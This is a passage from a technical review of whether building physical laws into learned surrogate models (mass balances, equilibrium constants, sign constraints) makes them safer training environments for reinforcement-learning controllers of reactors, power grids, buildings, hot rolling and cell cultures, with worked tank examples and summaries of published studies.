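*A Neural Network Inspired Formulation of Chemical Kinetics* (2020) applies the same principle to combustion. Its model divides the forward rate constant by the equilibrium constant K to get the reverse rate constant, rather than learning the reverse constant separately. It calculates K from tabulated enthalpies and entropies.

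*Mechanism discovery with thermodynamically consistent and atom conserving chemical reaction neural networks* (Döppel, Bracconi and Maestri, 2025) tests how much the equilibrium law adds to conservation. A chemical reaction neural network represents each reaction by one neuron. The usual rate formulas are built in, and training finds the constants and which substances react in what proportions. The basic version can learn proportions that do not balance. A later version adds a layer that conserves atoms, and *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) reports that this also made the network more robust to noisy and missing data. The newest version also multiplies each forward rate by 1 − Q/K, where Q is the current ratio of products to reactants. For the tank, Q is C_B/C_A, which gives the formula above.

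Döppel and colleagues trained all three on 20 simulated experiments with five substances and four reversible reactions, each with an equilibrium constant of 4. The experiments lasted 50 seconds, and the readings had 5 percent noise. All three models fitted them well. The test was to predict the concentrations at 500 seconds:

| Laws built in | Mass imbalance | Error at 500 s | Spread among ten trained copies | Fitted constants |
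|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate formulas | Over 50% | 526% | 235% | 48 |
| Rate formulas, atom conservation | 0% | 238% | 155% | 40 |
| Rate formulas, atom conservation, equilibrium | 0% | 0.17% | 0.12% | 20 |

Enforcing conservation alone cut the error by about half, but the model was still useless at 500 seconds. The model in the last row was given the simulation's exact equilibrium constants, which makes its result less impressive. By 500 seconds the mixture has reached equilibrium, where its composition depends on those constants and the starting amounts, not on how fast the reactions were. The experiment therefore shows the value of correct equilibrium data, but it doesn't test whether the learned rates are right before equilibrium.

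### Responses in the wrong direction

The balances alone fix the direction of some responses. For example, a warmer jacket always adds heat to the tank at first, because the temperature equation contains the term UA(T_c − T). Sign constraints on the network's weights can also guarantee that k rises with temperature.

Neither of these guarantees that the yield responds in the right direction. If a reaction releases heat, its equilibrium constant K falls as the temperature rises. Skogestad's reaction releases about 80 megajoules per kilomole, so if K is 4 at 444 kelvin, it is about 1.6 at 464 kelvin, and the highest possible conversion falls from 80 to 61 percent.

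Suppose that an engineer treats K as a constant 4. With a k of 0.38 per minute at 444 kelvin and the Arrhenius constants used earlier, the steady concentrations of product are:

| Temperature | Model with K fixed at 4 | True tank |
|---|---|---|
| 444 K | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 464 K | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The model is exactly right at 444 kelvin, its k is right at both temperatures, and it never exceeds its 80 percent limit. But it predicts that 20 degrees of heating will raise the yield, when heating actually lowers it. A sign constraint on k cannot correct this, because k does rise with temperature. The engineer also has to include the law for how K depends on temperature.

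### Wrong rates and missing mechanisms

The network from the earlier Arrhenius calculation, whose k levels off at 350 kelvin, satisfies every constraint so far except strict growth with temperature. A network whose k keeps rising, but far too slowly, satisfies that one too. It would still fail to predict the runaway, because these laws limit which states the reaction can reach but not how fast it reaches them.

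A missing mechanism is worse, because a constraint can then enforce the error. Suppose that B slowly decomposes into a by-product C, and that the engineer does not know this. The main reaction is irreversible here, with the same k of 0.38 per minute at 444 kelvin. The decomposition has a rate constant of 0.01 per minute at that temperature and twice the activation energy, so heating speeds it up more. The hybrid learns k correctly from measurements of A and predicts:

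| Temperature | C_B in the hybrid | C_B in the true tank |
|---|---|---|
| 444 K | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 464 K | 0.89 | 0.60 |

In the hybrid's two balances, all the converted A becomes B. The real yield peaks at about 447 kelvin, but the predicted yield keeps rising with temperature. A policy rewarded for product would therefore run the tank as hot as its limits allow. The model would fit the plant's records perfectly unless the plant also measured B, in which case the records at 444 kelvin would show 6 percent of the material missing.

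*Modelling Chemical Reaction Networks using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) points out that such equations cannot describe behaviour absent from the specified reactions. It adds a learned term to the equation for each measured substance, without assuming anything about the missing reactions. For a chemical oscillator, the combined equations predicted the period in new experimental settings more accurately than the theoretical equations alone. However, the separate corrections for each substance need not balance, so the model can again create mass, which the mass balances had ruled out.

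A compromise is to build in a weaker law that is certainly true. If the engineer adds a second learned rate s for the loss of B to unknown by-products, and restricts s to positive values or zero, the sum of the balances becomes

d(C_A + C_B)/dt = (F/V)[C_Af − (C_A + C_B)] − s

The model can now represent the decomposition, and it still can't predict more product than the feed allows. However, it has to learn another unknown function from data.

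Fouling, the build-up of deposits on the tank wall, affects heat transfer in the same hidden way. At Skogestad's operating point, the jacket removes about 4 megajoules a minute. If deposits halve UA, the jacket removes only 2, and the tank's contents at first warm by about half a degree a minute. A model that assumes a clean wall wrongly predicts a steady temperature, even though it conserves energy exactly.

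A network can sometimes detect a hidden change from recent measurements. In the light-controlled bioreactor, nobody measures the enzymes inside the cells, so Lovelett and colleagues gave the network ten readings taken five hours apart. The same approach could work for fouling, but only if the records cover periods with both clean and fouled walls.

### Do fewer possible errors make a safer training environment?

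Built-in physical laws are most useful when the reward depends on a quantity they limit. If the true steady concentration of product is 0.65, a data-driven surrogate can overstate it by any amount. A model that enforces mass balances and rules out negative concentrations can overstate it by at most 0.35, and adding the correct equilibrium constant reduces that limit to 0.15. These limits hold even in conditions absent from the plant's records, where no accuracy figure applies.

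Built-in physical laws also limit the errors that do the most damage in training. In the earlier example of 90 good policies and 10 poor ones, a poor policy usually won because some of its estimates were far too high. Capping overestimates removes the most extreme ones. Mohammadi and colleagues, who developed regional linear approximations for reactor models, similarly justify their constraints on the grounds that an optimiser may search regions with few data, and that a low training error does not guarantee a feasible or optimal solution in the real process. Lovelett and colleagues also expect physical laws to make "physically impossible (and potentially dangerous) outputs" less likely when a controller uses the model.

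Physically possible predictions do not rule out exploitation, which, as defined earlier, requires only that the model rank two policies in the wrong order. This happens in the tank with the by-product, where every concentration the hybrid predicts is possible. Running at 464 kelvin instead of 444 gains about 0.11 moles per litre in the hybrid but loses about 0.11 in the real tank.

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supports the same conclusion, since it makes no exception for models that obey conservation laws. The theorem does not cover continuous systems like the tank, but the by-product example shows that they can have the same problem. The paper also argues that good predictions are necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning, because safety depends on how the model ranks policies. Physical laws limit the size of some errors but do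 not by themselves ensure that the ranking is correct.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different risks. A law that caps the amount of product limits how much reward a policy can gain from a false yield, so the balances and the equilibrium law remove much of what a policy could exploit when the reward depends mostly on yield. Such a law doesn't limit the harm when the model fails to predict an overheated tank, because no conservation law rules out underestimating the temperature. When runaway is the main concern, the form of k(T) and the condition of the cooling system matter more than exact conservation.

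### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

An engineer who sees a model predict 1.1 moles of product from 1 mole of feed knows at once that the model is wrong. A prediction of 0.89 moles when the true figure is 0.60 is harder to spot because it looks like the result of good control. Built-in physical laws might therefore remove the errors that engineers would have caught, leave the ones they would miss, and make them trust the model more. This is untested, as no experiment has yet compared how often engineers notice the two kinds of error.

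In the experiment by Döppel and colleagues, a mass-balance check would have revealed errors in the basic network, whose imbalance exceeded 50 percent. The network that conserved atoms would have passed the same check with zero imbalance, although its predictions were wrong by 238 percent.

However, impossible predictions are useful as a warning only if someone looks for them. Training a policy takes tens of thousands of simulated steps or more, and the algorithm mainly reports the return, which an impossible yield increases. By the time an engineer inspects a trajectory, the policy may have learned from thousands of steps with impossible predictions. Data-driven surrogates also make plausible errors. One could predict 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B when both are 0.5, and a mass balance would not reveal the error.

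A model that enforces a physical law can still warn of network errors if a final layer corrects the network's predictions to satisfy that law. The simulator can record the size of each correction, and large corrections mark the conditions in which the network is unreliable. A serial hybrid provides no such warning, because its predictions satisfy the balances without correction.

Disagreement between separately trained copies can also be a sign of error. The ten copies of the atom-conserving network differed by 155 percent at 500 seconds, which would have alerted anyone who compared them. But comparing copies reveals only errors that vary between them. Ten copies of the tank model that omits the by-product would all predict about 0.89, because the mistake is in their shared equations.

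## Do policies trained in hybrid models work better in the real system?

The clearest test would be to fit a hybrid model and a data-driven surrogate to the same plant records, train one policy in each, and run both policies on the plant. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a real plant. Existing studies either compare the two kinds of model in a simulator or try only one of them, and few report enough to show whether errors in the model led the policy to learn the wrong actions.

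To judge whether policies trained in hybrid models work better in the real system, a reader needs the gap, Ĵ(π) − J(π), the return of policy π in its training model minus its return in the test system. Many studies instead report the shortfall, J(π_d) − J(π), where π_d is a policy trained directly in the test system. In the tank with the unknown by-product, a policy that runs at 464 kelvin yields 0.89 moles of product per litre in its training model but 0.60 in the test system, so the gap is 0.29. The best temperature yields about 0.71 in the test system, so the shortfall is 0.11.

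The gap can be large even when the shortfall is small. If the model overstated the yield by 0.29 at every temperature, the gap would be 0.29, but the shortfall would be zero because the model would still rank the temperatures correctly. A small shortfall shows that training worked, but only the gap measures how wrong the model's forecast was for the resulting policy.

### The same algorithm with and without physics

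The best-controlled comparison comes from robotics. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran one learning algorithm with two models on seven simulated tasks. The algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy for one episode in the true simulator, refits the model to all the data so far, and improves the policy on 16-step trajectories generated by the model.

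The first model is a plain network that predicts the next state. The second builds in the equation of motion for rigid bodies,

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q) = τ

where q contains the positions of the joints, the dots mark rates of change, and τ contains the motor torques. M describes how mass is distributed, the C term covers forces that arise from rotation, and G is gravity. One network learns the potential energy, which gives G. Another learns a triangular matrix L, and the model sets M = L Lᵀ, so a moving robot can never have negative kinetic energy. This is a serial hybrid, with known mechanics around learned masses and energies.

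Ramesh and Ravindran also measured how fast small deviations grow in each task, using

λ = (1/t) ln(|u_t| / |u_0|)

where u_0 is a small initial difference between two trajectories and u_t is the difference after time t. If λ is negative, the trajectories converge and early errors fade. If it is positive, errors grow exponentially.

| Task | Growth rate λ | One-step error, plain / physics (× 10⁻⁵) | Return, plain / physics |
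|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | −0.16 | 149 / 6 | 899 / 900 |
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 109 / 3 | 787 / 787 |
| Reacher | −0.01 | 127 / 5 | 943 / 943 |
| Cart-2-pole | 0.32 | 500 / 70 | 786 / 828 |
| Acrobot | 0.43 | 800 / 48 | 765 (failed) / 912 |
| Acro-3-bot | 0.62 | 1,322 / 156 | 740 (failed) / 929 |
| Cart-3-pole | 0.81 | 1,196 / 61 | 757 (failed) / 917 |

On the pendulum, adding physics to the model cut its error by a factor of about 30 but did not improve the policy's return. On the four tasks where small errors grow quickly, the version without physics failed on three, even though it had four times as much data as the version with physics. Physical structure therefore helped the policy mainly on tasks where small errors grow quickly.

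Errors in the tank model can shrink or grow, depending on the temperature. In the earlier example, reaction and cooling balance at 350 kelvin, and each extra degree adds 0.3 degrees a minute to the cooling. If C_A stays constant, an error's growth rate is the slope of the heating curve minus 0.3. At 350 kelvin this is 3 × 8750/350² − 0.3, or about −0.09 per minute, so a one-degree error shrinks to 0.4 degrees within ten minutes. At 360 kelvin the reaction is twice as fast and the growth rate is about +0.11, so the same error grows to almost 3 degrees. A comparison at the normal operating point could therefore show no benefit from including physics, even though the same two models would produce very different policies near runaway.

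The experiment favoured the physics version, because the robots had no friction and never touched anything, which made the built-in equation exactly right. The algorithm also collected fresh data with each new policy, which corrected the model in the states the policy reached. Few operators would allow that on a reactor, although the plain network failed even with the fresh data.

Ramesh and Ravindran compared imagined trajectories with true ones. On Cart-3-pole, the error summed over 16 steps was 18.3 for the plain network and 1.4 for the Lagrangian one. This error measures the gap in predicted states, not in return. *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of network in Dyna, another algorithm that learns from both true and imagined experience, and also tests it only in simulation.

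### A power grid where the best predictor trained no usable policy

Cestero, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) replaced a slow grid simulator with faster models in *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*. The simulated grid has a wind farm, a solar plant, three groups of consumers, a battery and a connection to the main network. Every 15 minutes the policy decides how much wind and solar power to accept and whether to charge the battery. The reward is the negative of the sum of the energy lost and 100 times a penalty for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits.

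Five of the models were data-driven: a neural network, a linear regression, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Cestero and colleagues trained each of them on two sets of 100,000 transitions from the simulator. One set came from isolated, evenly spread states and the other from a policy that acted at random.

The sixth model was physics-informed and consisted of three networks, which calculated the feasible output of the generators, the feasible output of the battery, and the voltages that balance the power flows. The networks learned without recorded transitions, because their training loss measured only how far their outputs violated the grid's equations.

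Cestero and colleagues trained a policy in each of their models and tested it in the original simulator after each update. Only the physics-informed model produced a policy clearly better than random. That policy scored about as well as one trained in the simulator itself and took half the training time. The physics-informed model also had the lowest error when the models had to predict whole episodes, whether the actions were random or chosen by an expert policy. On held-out transitions, XGBoost scored best, with the physics-informed model close behind.

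This is the clearest example of a model that predicts held-out data more accurately but is a worse training environment. It is weaker evidence about hybrids for real plants, because the physics-informed model had the simulator's exact equations, including the constants of every line, so the network was in effect a fast copy of a known model. It also used the exact reward formula, which the data-driven models had to learn. Nobody has such exact equations for a real grid, let alone for a reactor with an unknown rate law.

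The method also needed simulator data to detect grid collapse, which ends an episode. The physics-informed network always returns some voltage, even where the equations have no solution, so Cestero and colleagues trained a separate classifier on about 137,000 simulator transitions, including every collapse they had recorded. Their claim that the method needs no simulator samples leaves out this data. An operator could not collect equivalent data from a plant that has never tripped.

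The data-driven models might also have performed better with different training data. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by three members of the same group, found that data from a policy designed to visit as many different states as possible help a surrogate generalise. The later comparison used only data from evenly spread states and random actions.

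The policies trained in the XGBoost model failed in the original simulator, but the published learning curves don't show why, because they only plot returns in that simulator. The policies may have earned high returns in the XGBoost model by exploiting its errors, or they may have found nothing useful to learn there. The returns in each surrogate were available throughout training and would have shown which of these happened.

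Other papers add little independent support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) follows almost the same procedure, including the classifier for the end of an episode, so agreement between the two would not be a second test. A review, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), also reports 50 percent faster training with physics-informed surrogates, but faster training does not show that the policies work better in the real system.

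### Data-driven models that did train useful policies

Policies trained in surrogates without physics can still work. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) concerns a fluid that churns because it is heated from below. The policy should calm the flow and so lower the Nusselt number, the ratio of the heat carried through the fluid to what conduction alone would carry. In the full simulation, all the policies trained in surrogates did clearly better than no control, though none matched a policy trained directly in that simulation.

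The policy's performance depended a good deal on the data used to fit the surrogate. Training in a surrogate fitted to random actions lowered the Nusselt number to 3.31 after 200,000 simulated steps, and further training did not help. Training in one fitted to data from the policy's own behaviour gave worse results at first but lowered the number to 2.97 after 600,000 steps. The surrogates ran about 25 times faster than the full simulation, so the longer training took only 17 minutes.

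This suggests that better data might have provided some of the benefit that physics provided for the grid. Collecting such data takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a plant it requires letting a half-trained policy run the process.

*Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) describes policies trained in several learned black-box models of a rock-breaking machine. The policies breached the lower boundary of the permitted workspace to very different degrees, depending on which model they were trained in. The experimenters excluded the policies from the worst-performing model and tested the rest in a second simulator and on the real machine. The study did not include a hybrid model, so it doesn't show whether adding physics would have reduced the breaches.

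### A reactor trained from 6,000 records

*A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model*, from the University of Utah, is the closest study to the running example. It describes a hybrid model of a stirred tank reactor that serves as a training environment. In an explicit hybrid, the network's output goes into a formula that gives the result directly, whereas in an implicit one the unknown appears on both sides of an equation and the solver has to iterate until the two sides are equal. The software can differentiate the whole model, including the network, so it can use the derivatives to find the solution and then to update the network.

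A time step that uses the reaction rate at its end, rather than at its start, is a simple case:

C_A(t+Δt) = C_A(t) + Δt [ (F/V)(C_Af − C_A(t+Δt)) − k C_A(t+Δt) ]

In the previous section's example, a one-minute Euler step took the concentration of A from 0.5 to −0.44. With the same numbers, this equation gives (0.5 + 0.11)/(1 + 0.11 + 2), or about 0.20. The exact answer is 0.11, so the step is still inaccurate, but it no longer produces a negative concentration that a policy could exploit. The equation can be rearranged by hand here, but when k is a network that depends on the new temperature, the solver has to find the answer iteratively.

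The Utah model was more accurate than an explicit hybrid, and both models could learn from noisy data. The policy trained in the Utah model outperformed real-time optimisation, a standard method that periodically recalculates the best operating point. The policy did nearly as well as a conventional gradient-based optimiser and a policy trained directly on the reactor. Building the Utah model took 6,000 historical data points, while training directly on the reactor took over 60,000 interactions.

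The tenfold reduction in data understates the practical difference, because historical points come from ordinary operation, while the 60,000 interactions include every bad action the policy tried during training. The reactor was presumably simulated for that reason.

The comparison shows a small shortfall. It does not show that physics was responsible, because it includes no policy trained in a black-box model fitted to the same 6,000 points. It also does not compare the return the hybrid predicted with the return obtained in the reactor. No policy was trained in the explicit hybrid, so it is unknown whether that model's larger error would have produced a worse policy. The robotics results suggest that this depends on how close to runaway the reactor operates.

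### Hot rolling: a visible drop on transfer

One study does show the gap, in hot rolling, where steel passes repeatedly between rollers until it has the right thickness. The schedule of passes also determines the size of the metal's crystal grains, and therefore its strength. In *A Hybrid Model for Hot Rolling Pass Schedule Design Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kemmerling, Frahm and colleagues trained a policy that chooses the next thickness and the pause before the next pass, for up to five passes. Their reference was RoCaT, an established simulator from RWTH Aachen University.

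Their hybrid is structured differently from the tank's. It uses simple formulas to estimate quantities such as heat loss, rolling force and grain size, then feeds these estimates to gradient-boosted trees as extra inputs. The trees were trained on RoCaT's results, with a separate model for each quantity and each pass. Nothing forces their output to obey the formulas, so the hybrid's predictions aren't guaranteed to be physically consistent.

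The physics helped most predictions modestly and made one worse:

| Quantity | Typical value | Average error, data only | Average error, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain size (µm) | 107 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Recrystallised share (%) | 55.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Yield strength (MPa) | 281 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Temperature (°C) | 1,061 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Grain size matters most here, because the reward falls as thickness and grain size move further from their targets and as energy use rises. Kemmerling and colleagues sampled extreme settings, such as a very large reduction in one pass, less often than ordinary ones. They argue that the model only needs to be accurate enough at these settings for the policy to learn to avoid them. This works if the model's errors there are small or underestimate the reward, but a large overestimate would teach the policy to choose those settings.

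The policies trained for 2,500 steps in the hybrid, then for another 500 in RoCaT. In the hybrid, they reached rewards similar to those of policies trained only in RoCaT. After the move to RoCaT, their reward started well below that level but recovered quickly. Someone who had looked only at the hybrid rewards would have thought the policies needed no more training. The drop appears in curves averaged over three policies, but its size is not reported.

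Total training time fell from 43.6 hours to 7.6, including ten minutes in the hybrid. Kemmerling and colleagues concede that the policies trained only in RoCaT had roughly converged halfway through, so a fairer comparison is about 22 hours against 7.6. Most of the time was spent accessing RoCaT through a remote service, which took about a minute per step. An earlier project with direct access needed 24 hours for 20,000 steps, and at that speed 2,500 steps would take only three hours. The totals also exclude the time spent sampling RoCaT for the hybrid's training data.

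The study transferred the policy from one model to a better one, so the extra 500 steps of trial and error could not damage anything. In a real rolling mill, those steps would be 500 passes of hot steel under a policy that performs poorly at first. The study also did not train a policy in the data-only model, which might have worked nearly as well, since its errors were only about a fifth larger.

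### Cell cultures: learning from three batches

The case for using physical knowledge is stronger in biomanufacturing, because a process may have only a handful of recorded batches. *Opportunities of Hybrid Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Cell Therapy Manufacturing Process Control* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies a culture of erythroblasts, the precursors of red blood cells. The cells release a substance that slows their growth and that nobody can measure. Replacing the liquid in the vessel removes the substance but costs money. The policy can replace the liquid at most once during a 30-hour run and decides when to do so. Its reward is the number of cells gained per dollar.

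The hybrid contains two growth equations, with a random error added to each and a growth rate that varies from batch to batch. It has no neural network. In place of a single best estimate of the constants, it keeps a whole distribution of values that fit the data, p(θ | D), and the policy maximises the average return over that distribution:

𝒥(π) = E_θ [ J(π; θ) ]

Averaging a policy's return over the hybrid's plausible models reduces the effect of errors that happen to favour that policy. Suppose one policy would earn 20 under one in ten plausible models and 8 under the rest, while another would earn 10 under all of them. If training used a single model that happened to be an optimistic one, it would produce the first policy. Training in the hybrid would produce the second, because the first averages only 9.2. Averaging doesn't help when all the plausible models share the same mistake, such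 as a missing by-product.

With 20 batches of data and the highest levels of noise and variation, the hybrid model's error in predicted cell density after 30 hours was 0.44 million cells per millilitre, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary mechanistic model fitted by least squares. With three batches, the errors were 1.11 and 1.57, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. For the unmeasured inhibitor, which largely determines when to change the liquid, the hybrid's error was about half the mechanistic model's, regardless of the number of batches.

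Zheng and colleagues conclude that their method can outperform optimisation with the ordinary model. However, the "real" process was a simulator that used the same two growth equations as the hybrid, plus noise, so the hybrid had the right structure from the start. The result supports tracking uncertainty when data are scarce, but it doesn't show whether a hybrid beats a black box, because the ordinary model was also mechanistic. The published errors are again for predicted states (densities and inhibitor levels) rather than return.

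### Buildings: from the model to a real office

Buildings are slow, usually forgiving and full of sensors, which makes them easier to experiment on than reactors. One early study shows how much can be learned without leaving the model. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, fitted a physically consistent network to more than three years of data from a flat in Switzerland. The network predicts the room temperature as T = D + E. D is a learned part that the heating cannot influence, and E follows

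E_{k+1} = E_k + a u_k − b (T_k − T_k^out) − c (T_k − T_k^neigh)

where u is the heating power and the last two terms are heat losses to the outside and to the neighbouring room. Because u enters in a straight line, a standard solver can calculate the best possible heating schedule for any stretch of weather. Few training environments allow this.

The learned policies came close to that optimum, which assumed perfect knowledge of the future. They used about as much energy and had a little over 20 percent more discomfort. They needed the equivalent of five to six years of simulated operation to outperform simple rules, and one of the ten policies did clearly worse than the others. The algorithm keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one, because policies also exploit errors in their own value estimates. This does not protect against errors in the building model, since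 both estimates are learned from the same simulated data.

Di Natale and colleagues trained and scored the policies in the same network, so there was no gap between the training and test environments. Their result shows that the algorithm can find the best behaviour a model allows, but not whether the real flat would respond as the network did.

Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) deployed a policy in a student office in Syracuse, New York, in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their model adds a learned temperature change to the current temperature at every 15-minute step. It uses separate networks for heating and cooling power and for all other influences, and positive weights guarantee that adding heat always raises the predicted room temperature.

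Jiang and colleagues compared the constrained model with an LSTM, the recurrent network also used in the river and sewage studies. The LSTM's day-ahead predictions were off by 0.38 degrees Celsius on average, and the constrained model's by 0.41. They then changed the heating or cooling power to five levels between −4 and 4 kilowatts and added up every predicted temperature response in the wrong direction. The models with hard constraints had no such responses, however much data they were trained on. The LSTM had many, and training it on more data made them worse. In one example, the LSTM's predicted temperature hardly changed across the whole range of power.

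In that example, a policy would learn to leave the heating off if heating reduces the reward and has no effect on the room. The LSTM's average error of 0.38 degrees does not reveal this, because the records contain only the power levels that the old controller chose.

A policy trained in the constrained model ran the office's ventilation and cooling, first in a pilot test and then officially from 13 February 2025. Compared with a standard rule-based controller, it cut the heating and cooling load at the air handler by 31.4 percent, mainly by letting in cool outdoor air. Discomfort fell from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours a day. The office could run only one controller at a time, so the two controllers ran in different weather.

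The policy also needed repairs along the way. The model had learned how much heat students give off, but by then the students had moved out and been replaced by heat lamps, which gave off less heat than the model predicted. The model therefore overestimated the room temperature, and the policy kept cooling a room that had not reached its upper temperature limit. The direction of every response was still correct, but a sign constraint does not account for changes in occupancy.

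On 7 March, Jiang and colleagues updated the model and the policy with data recorded since the lamps arrived. Four days later, the weather was much warmer than any in those data. The office temperature rose above its limit, and the policy switched the cooling off. To fix this, they kept the model and retrained the policy in it with all the historical weather.

This second failure had a different cause from the failures in earlier sections. A policy is a neural network too, and it has to extrapolate in conditions that were absent from its training. A tank policy trained only with feed at 300 kelvin could respond badly to feed at 320 kelvin, even if the hybrid predicts the effect of warmer feed perfectly. Training in a model that contains physics does not build that physics into the policy. The physics does make the problem easier to fix, because engineers can train the policy on varied weather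 or feed in simulation wherever the model is reliable.

The office experiment did not test a policy trained in the LSTM, so it cannot show how much of the saving depended on including physics in the model. The closest available comparison is *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, which tested a related physics-based model and an LSTM in a predictive controller, using the detailed building simulator EnergyPlus. With the physics-based model, the controller shifted much of the load away from peak hours. The LSTM was unsuitable for the task because, although it again predicted accurately, it responded incorrectly to changes in its inputs. A predictive controller replans at every step, so this result may not transfer exactly to a learned policy.

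Some evidence suggests that black-box models can also work. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which policies for underfloor heating, trained in two black-box models, cut costs by 19.4 percent in a separate simulator. Some of their own LSTMs also passed the response test with no violations, after repeated attempts. They object that success depended on a lucky training run, and that the LSTM's responses could get worse while its accuracy stayed the same.

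Jiang and colleagues list six earlier trials of reinforcement learning in real buildings. Two used physics-informed models and saved about 48 percent and up to 33 percent of energy. Two used conventional physical simulators and saved 14 and about 17 percent, and one used a simple network of thermal resistances and capacities and saved between 15 and 50 percent. The buildings, seasons and existing controllers all differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. None of the six is listed as using a purely data-driven training environment. For the office they studied, they reported the saving against the old controller but did not compare it with the saving the model had predicted.

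### Industrial batches: gains that exist only in the model

Chemical companies have tried the method on models of their own processes. In *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Rendall and colleagues trained a policy in a detailed first-principles simulation of a Dow batch reactor that makes polyols, an ingredient of polyurethane foams. The policy sets the temperature and the flows of two reactants, ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. It has to finish the batch as early as possible with two quality measures, a safety measure and the leftover oxide on target.

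Within the existing limits on feeds and temperature, the policy learned to do roughly what the plant already did. This is a useful check on the simulator, because records from the real plant agree with it. Zhu and colleagues then raised the limits, and the policy finished 18 percent sooner by feeding the oxides faster, with pauses for them to react. All of the improvement therefore comes from conditions in which the plant has never run. It may well be real, since chemists would expect faster feeding to shorten a batch. But the same behaviour would appear if the model underestimated how much heat builds up when unreacted oxide accumulates, and the policy was scored in the same simulator it was trained in.

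In *Applying Reinforcement Learning for Batch Trajectory Optimization in an Industrial Chemical Process*, Rendall, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained policies in two environments, a first-principles model and an LSTM that learned from both plant records and the first-principles model's estimates. The LSTM was meant to correct inaccuracies in the physics, so it was a kind of hybrid, and the project again did not include a purely data-driven model. The optimised batches were predicted to earn 3 percent more profit than current practice. A modest error in either model could account for a gain of that size, and Rendall and colleagues report no trial batch that would rule this out.

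## What does the added physics cost in fit, data and modelling effort?

Adding physics can make a model's predictions less accurate. The office model with sign constraints had a slightly larger day-ahead error than the LSTM (0.41 against 0.38 degrees), and the hot-rolling hybrid predicted temperature less accurately than the data-only model. Those losses are small, and in a training environment a more correct response to actions may outweigh them. The losses can be much larger when a built-in equation is wrong, or when faulty measurements contradict a correct equation. Engineers also have to spend time writing, fitting and maintaining the equations, and solving them adds computing time.

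### A rate law of the wrong order

Suppose that the reaction in the tank is second order, so that its true rate is r = k C_A², but the engineer builds in a first-order law, r = k_1 C_A. If all the data come from a concentration of 0.5 moles per litre, the model fits them when

k_1 × 0.5 = k × 0.5², so k_1 = 0.5 k

At 1 mole per litre the model then predicts a rate of 0.5 k, which is half the true rate of k.

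Replacing k_1 with a network k_NN(T) does not help, because the network has only one output at a given temperature and would need to output 0.5 k at the low concentration and k at the high one. Fitting it to more data only produces a compromise between these two values. With k = 1 and equally many rate readings at the two concentrations, the least-squares fit is k_NN = 0.9. The predicted rates are then 0.45 and 0.90, while the true ones are 0.25 and 1.00, so the model is 80 percent too high at the low concentration and 10 percent too low at the high one.

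A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, but a hybrid model is also constrained by its physical equations. Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that a hybrid may therefore perform worse than ordinary machine learning if its equations are inaccurate.

Sobhani, Toliati and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid predictive modeling approach for catalyzed polymerization reactors*, fitted a fixed rate law to data from the four best batches in a Belgian resin maker's reactor, which had almost no side reactions. The law predicted a batch of this kind well but failed when side reactions occurred. They then let a neural network vary the reaction rate and the proportions in which the ingredients react. In the batches that had gone most wrong, this cut the average error for the two main ingredients by 84 and 86 percent.

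### When the network absorbs the error

The same remedy works for the second-order tank. If the network receives the concentration as well as the temperature, it can learn the product k C_A, and the model fits at both concentrations. But k_NN is then no longer a rate constant, and the model can no longer extrapolate in concentration. If the network's output levels off above 1 mole per litre, the model predicts a rate of 2k at 2 moles per litre, where the true rate is 4k.

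A network that receives only the temperature can also hide the error if temperature and concentration always changed together in the records. Suppose the tank has run either at 320 kelvin with 1 mole of A per litre or at 350 kelvin with 0.5. With the Arrhenius constants used earlier, the true k is 10.4 times higher at 350 kelvin. The network compensates for the missing factor of C_A by learning an increase of only 5.2 times, and the model fits every record perfectly. If a policy later enriches the feed until the tank holds 1 mole per litre at 350 kelvin, the reaction releases twice the heat that the model predicts. The mass and energy balances still hold, and temperature and concentration are each within their recorded ranges.

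In *Hybrid Modelling for Reaction Network Simulation in Syngas Methanol Production*, Kay, Vega-Ramon and Zhang (2025) built two hybrid models of methanol synthesis from 16 laboratory experiments and tested them on 22 others. One used a Langmuir-Hinshelwood law, a standard description of reactions on a catalyst's surface, simplified by merging several effects into each rate constant. The other used a power law, in which the rate depends on powers of the pressures, with a correction that makes it agree with chemical equilibrium.

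| | Simplified Langmuir-Hinshelwood | Power law with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Test error | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Average width of the uncertainty range | 17% | 13% |

The fitted constants are a reason to prefer the power-law hybrid to the Langmuir-Hinshelwood hybrid, whereas the training errors don't favour either. A rate constant should rise steadily with temperature, but one in the Langmuir-Hinshelwood hybrid took the values 0.0040, 0.0047, 0.0027, 0.0120 and 0.0050 at five temperatures from 453 to 493 kelvin. All the rate constants in the power-law hybrid followed the Arrhenius equation, although the model did not impose it.

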